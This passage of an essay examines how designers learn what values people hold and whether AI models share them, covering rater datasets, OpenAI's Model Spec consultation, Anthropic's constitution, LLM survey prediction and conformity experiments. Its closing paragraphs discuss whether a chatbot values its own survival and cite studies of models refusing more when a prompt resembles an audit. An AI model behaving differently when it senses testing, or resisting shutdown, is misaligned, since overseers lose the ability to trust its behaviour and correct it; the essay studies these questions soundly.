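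The exact percentage is somewhat uncertain. Another language model judged which values the responses expressed, and it agreed with the researchers' labels between 80 and 91 per cent of the time. The main analysis also left out every case in which someone picked the ordinary response, so it may understate how often people were content with one. But the models' lean was consistent, and it limits what raters can teach a chatbot. Someone who wants comfort from their faith after a death can't show that by choosing among four secular replies, and when Zhang and colleagues took four responses from a model in the usual way, only 15 per cent of the sets included even one that expressed traditional values.

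A simple remedy was to ask a model to write four responses at once that represented "diverse values", which raised the share of sets with a traditional response to 60 per cent. A single model used in this way gave better training data than 21 models used in the usual way. The 21 models all lean in the same direction, as twenty essays in praise of solitude would, so they are a less varied sample than their number suggests.

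Zhang and colleagues used the new method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. In more than 2,500 cases, at least ten people judged the same responses, so other researchers can study how much raters disagree instead of just averaging their judgments. Raters also explained their choice in 44 per cent of the comparisons. These explanations could be more useful than additional comparisons, because two people may pick the same response for different reasons.

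AI companies also write down how their models should behave, and some have asked outsiders for comments. OpenAI, which calls its document the Model Spec, ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people and then a larger public exercise. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, whose views the company compared with the Model Spec. OpenAI found that they largely agreed with the document, and it made changes where they did not. According to a news summary, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), agreement was 80 per cent, the participants came from more than 50 countries, and the changes included rules on political content.

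A thousand people are enough for a good estimate of average opinion if the sample is fair. But if they are spread over 50 countries, there are only about twenty per country, which is too few to show that most people in one country object. An agreement rate also depends on the questions asked, since people who all want an honest chatbot may still disagree about how blunt it should be.

Anthropic relied more on the judgement of its authors. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the company intends for its Claude models. The two lead authors wrote it with colleagues and, according to the title page, "several Claude models". Azar reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) that the main change was from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, although the company kept some absolute bans, such as one on helping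 with biological weapons. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude models use it to write some of the training material.

Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy. Fifteen well-chosen people can catch mistakes that insiders would miss, but they can't show how common a value is. The Claude models don't add independent opinions, because Anthropic has trained them on written principles since 2023, so it can't count their agreement as further support for its principles.

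The authors could fairly reply that they were not conducting a survey. A company may want its model to be honest because honesty is right, popular or not. But then the authors need a reason to trust their own moral judgement over other people's, just as a philosopher does when strangers disagree with her about the magistrate. A writer on Lawfare, a site about law and security, asked which outsiders might have a role in shaping the constitution. The answer matters more if the constitution rests on its authors' judgement than if it rests on a survey, since other people can at least repeat a survey.

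### Asking a language model what people value

A designer who can't survey everyone might ask a language model to predict what people would say, much as researchers have proposed doing for a single patient. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, tried this with people's beliefs about others, using a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Worldwide, 69 per cent were willing to give 1 per cent of their income to help deal with climate change, but people thought only 43 per cent of others were.

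Four language models estimated, for each country, what percentage of people its residents believed were willing to pay. When the models were given facts about the country, including the percentage actually willing to pay, Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most accurate. It was off by about 5 percentage points on average, roughly the same as an ordinary statistical model fitted to the survey, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by nearly 15. When the models were given only the country's name, the best one was off by 7.6 points. All four did worse in poorer countries and in countries where fewer people use the internet, where a designer is also least likely to know anybody.

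In countries where more people are willing to pay, people also expect others to be more willing, as they would if they were projecting. The predictions of the two least accurate models followed actual willingness too closely, so they implied more social projection than the survey found.

This is one study of one topic, and newer models may do better. It also tested averages for whole countries, which are much easier to predict than individual answers. Still, it fits well with what Zhang and colleagues found. A single instruction was enough to bring out other values in the models they studied, so they did not think the models lacked knowledge of those values. A language model can therefore produce a decent estimate of what people in Peru believe and still, when a Peruvian asks it for advice, write as if she were a secular professional. A designer who wants to know what people value should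 ask the model about a particular group and check some of its answers against a real survey, rather than treat its ordinary responses as a sample of human opinion.

### From human minds to a machine's

When a chatbot writes that it would hate to be switched off, many readers will take this as a wish. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) explains this reaction by noting that, until recently, almost all fluent, responsive language came from people. Readers learned to treat it as a sign of a mind. They already did so in the 1960s with ELIZA, a fairly simple pattern-matching program, and today's models are far more fluent.

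Billions of people dislike the thought of dying, but they all inherited their minds from the same evolutionary history, so they may count as little more than one example of what minds in general want. Other animals add less evidence than we might hope, because they share much of that history. In terms of Goodman's marbles, people have drawn billions from one bag. This is excellent evidence about the rest of that bag, but a machine comes from a different one.

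The case against attributing human motives to machines rests on how people came to have those motives. People fear death and want food, status and company at least partly because ancestors who had these motives left more descendants. A language model has no such ancestors and has never been hungry, so the principle that like causes have like effects gives no reason to expect it to share these motives. Capraro argues similarly that people use language as creatures with bodies, needs, memories and obligations to one another, and that a machine can produce similar sentences by a very different process.

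Yudkowsky had warned designers about the same mistake in 2004. He thought people who wanted to give an AI a list of moral rules were imagining how an attentive human student would respond to those rules. The student would use emotions she shares with her teacher to interpret them, and nobody would notice how much she had added. In his example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces, because it was never taught why people care about smiles.

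That example fits language models less well, because their developers train them on vast amounts of text, including people's explanations of why they smile. This training is the best argument on the other side, because people's values affect what they write. A model predicting the next line of a letter of complaint will do better if it captures what the writer wants and why. People also learn many of their values from what others say and write, so the values of people and language models have at least one cause in common. Developers add more human influence when they train a model on raters' choices or on a written constitution. We should therefore expect language models to resemble people more than an arbitrary machine would, in bad habits as well as good ones.

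But a person and a model can express the same value for different reasons. A homesick soldier writes a sad letter because he misses his family, while someone who has read a thousand such letters can write a convincing one without missing anybody. Training on human text makes a model likely to produce the words people use when they have a certain value, but how much of the value it acquires beyond the words is an open question.

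### Telling a value from a familiar story

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, shows how easily the words can mislead. He gave three language models a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a person must say which of three lines matches another after several people have given the same wrong answer. Human participants go along with the group a little over a third of the time. When Bose presented the task as routine, none of the models went along with the wrong answer on the standard lines. When he told them they were taking part in a replication of Asch's experiment, one model, gpt-oss-120B, did so 83 per cent of the time, sometimes stating the correct answer before giving the group's. The other two still almost never conformed.

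A researcher who had run only the labelled version on that model might have concluded that it cares about fitting in even more than people do. A better explanation is that the label prompted the model to behave like a participant in a famous experiment, or that the model treated the word "conformity" as an instruction. When Bose replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols but kept the label, the rate fell to 39 per cent. He was studying biases rather than values, and this result comes from one model, but the same method could test values. If a model seems to value something, a researcher can remove cues that might suggest a familiar story and see whether the behaviour remains.

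Bose also tried describing the models in a single sentence as warm, cooperative and fond of harmony. With this description and the label, Llama 3.3 70B went along with the group 46 per cent of the time on the standard lines, but only 4 per cent on the invented symbols. If values must be harder to change than this, human beings don't fully meet the requirement either, because the people in the Swedish park defended opinions they had never held after seeing them on their own form.

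We can treat the chatbot's remark about being switched off in the same way as the remark by Anna's mother. Her remark was strong evidence because a woman who would refuse treatment was eight times as likely to make it as one who would accept treatment. Suppose a chatbot, when asked, would write such a sentence 90 per cent of the time if it valued its own survival, and 75 per cent of the time if it were only continuing in the way that people usually write. The sentence then multiplies the odds that the chatbot values its survival by just 1.2, so someone who began with a probability of 10 per cent should move to about 12 per cent. These figures are invented, but the true percentages are probably close together too, because human writing is full of the fear of death.

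A machine's behaviour is better evidence of its values than what it writes about itself, but this evidence has the weakness that Armstrong and Mindermann described. A modeller can dismiss the idea that an employee always does the opposite of what he wants, because no human is like that. She has much less reason to dismiss a strange explanation of a machine's behaviour, because her sense of what is strange comes from knowing people. Her own case is least reliable as a guide to machines, and she also has the fewest other assumptions to rely on when judging them.

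She has one advantage with machines that she lacks with people, because developers can find out a good deal about how they made the machine. Anthropic says it published its constitution partly so that people can tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended. If a model acts against the document, something in the training has gone wrong. If it acts in line with the document, it may have the values described there, or it may behave that way only in the situations people usually test. Similarly, the two colleagues who filled in honest expenses for twenty years looked equally honest until the firm stopped checking receipts. Tests of a machine would have to include situations that don't look like tests, and these are hard to arrange. Bose cites studies in which models refused more requests when a prompt resembled an audit and complied with more when it seemed hypothetical.
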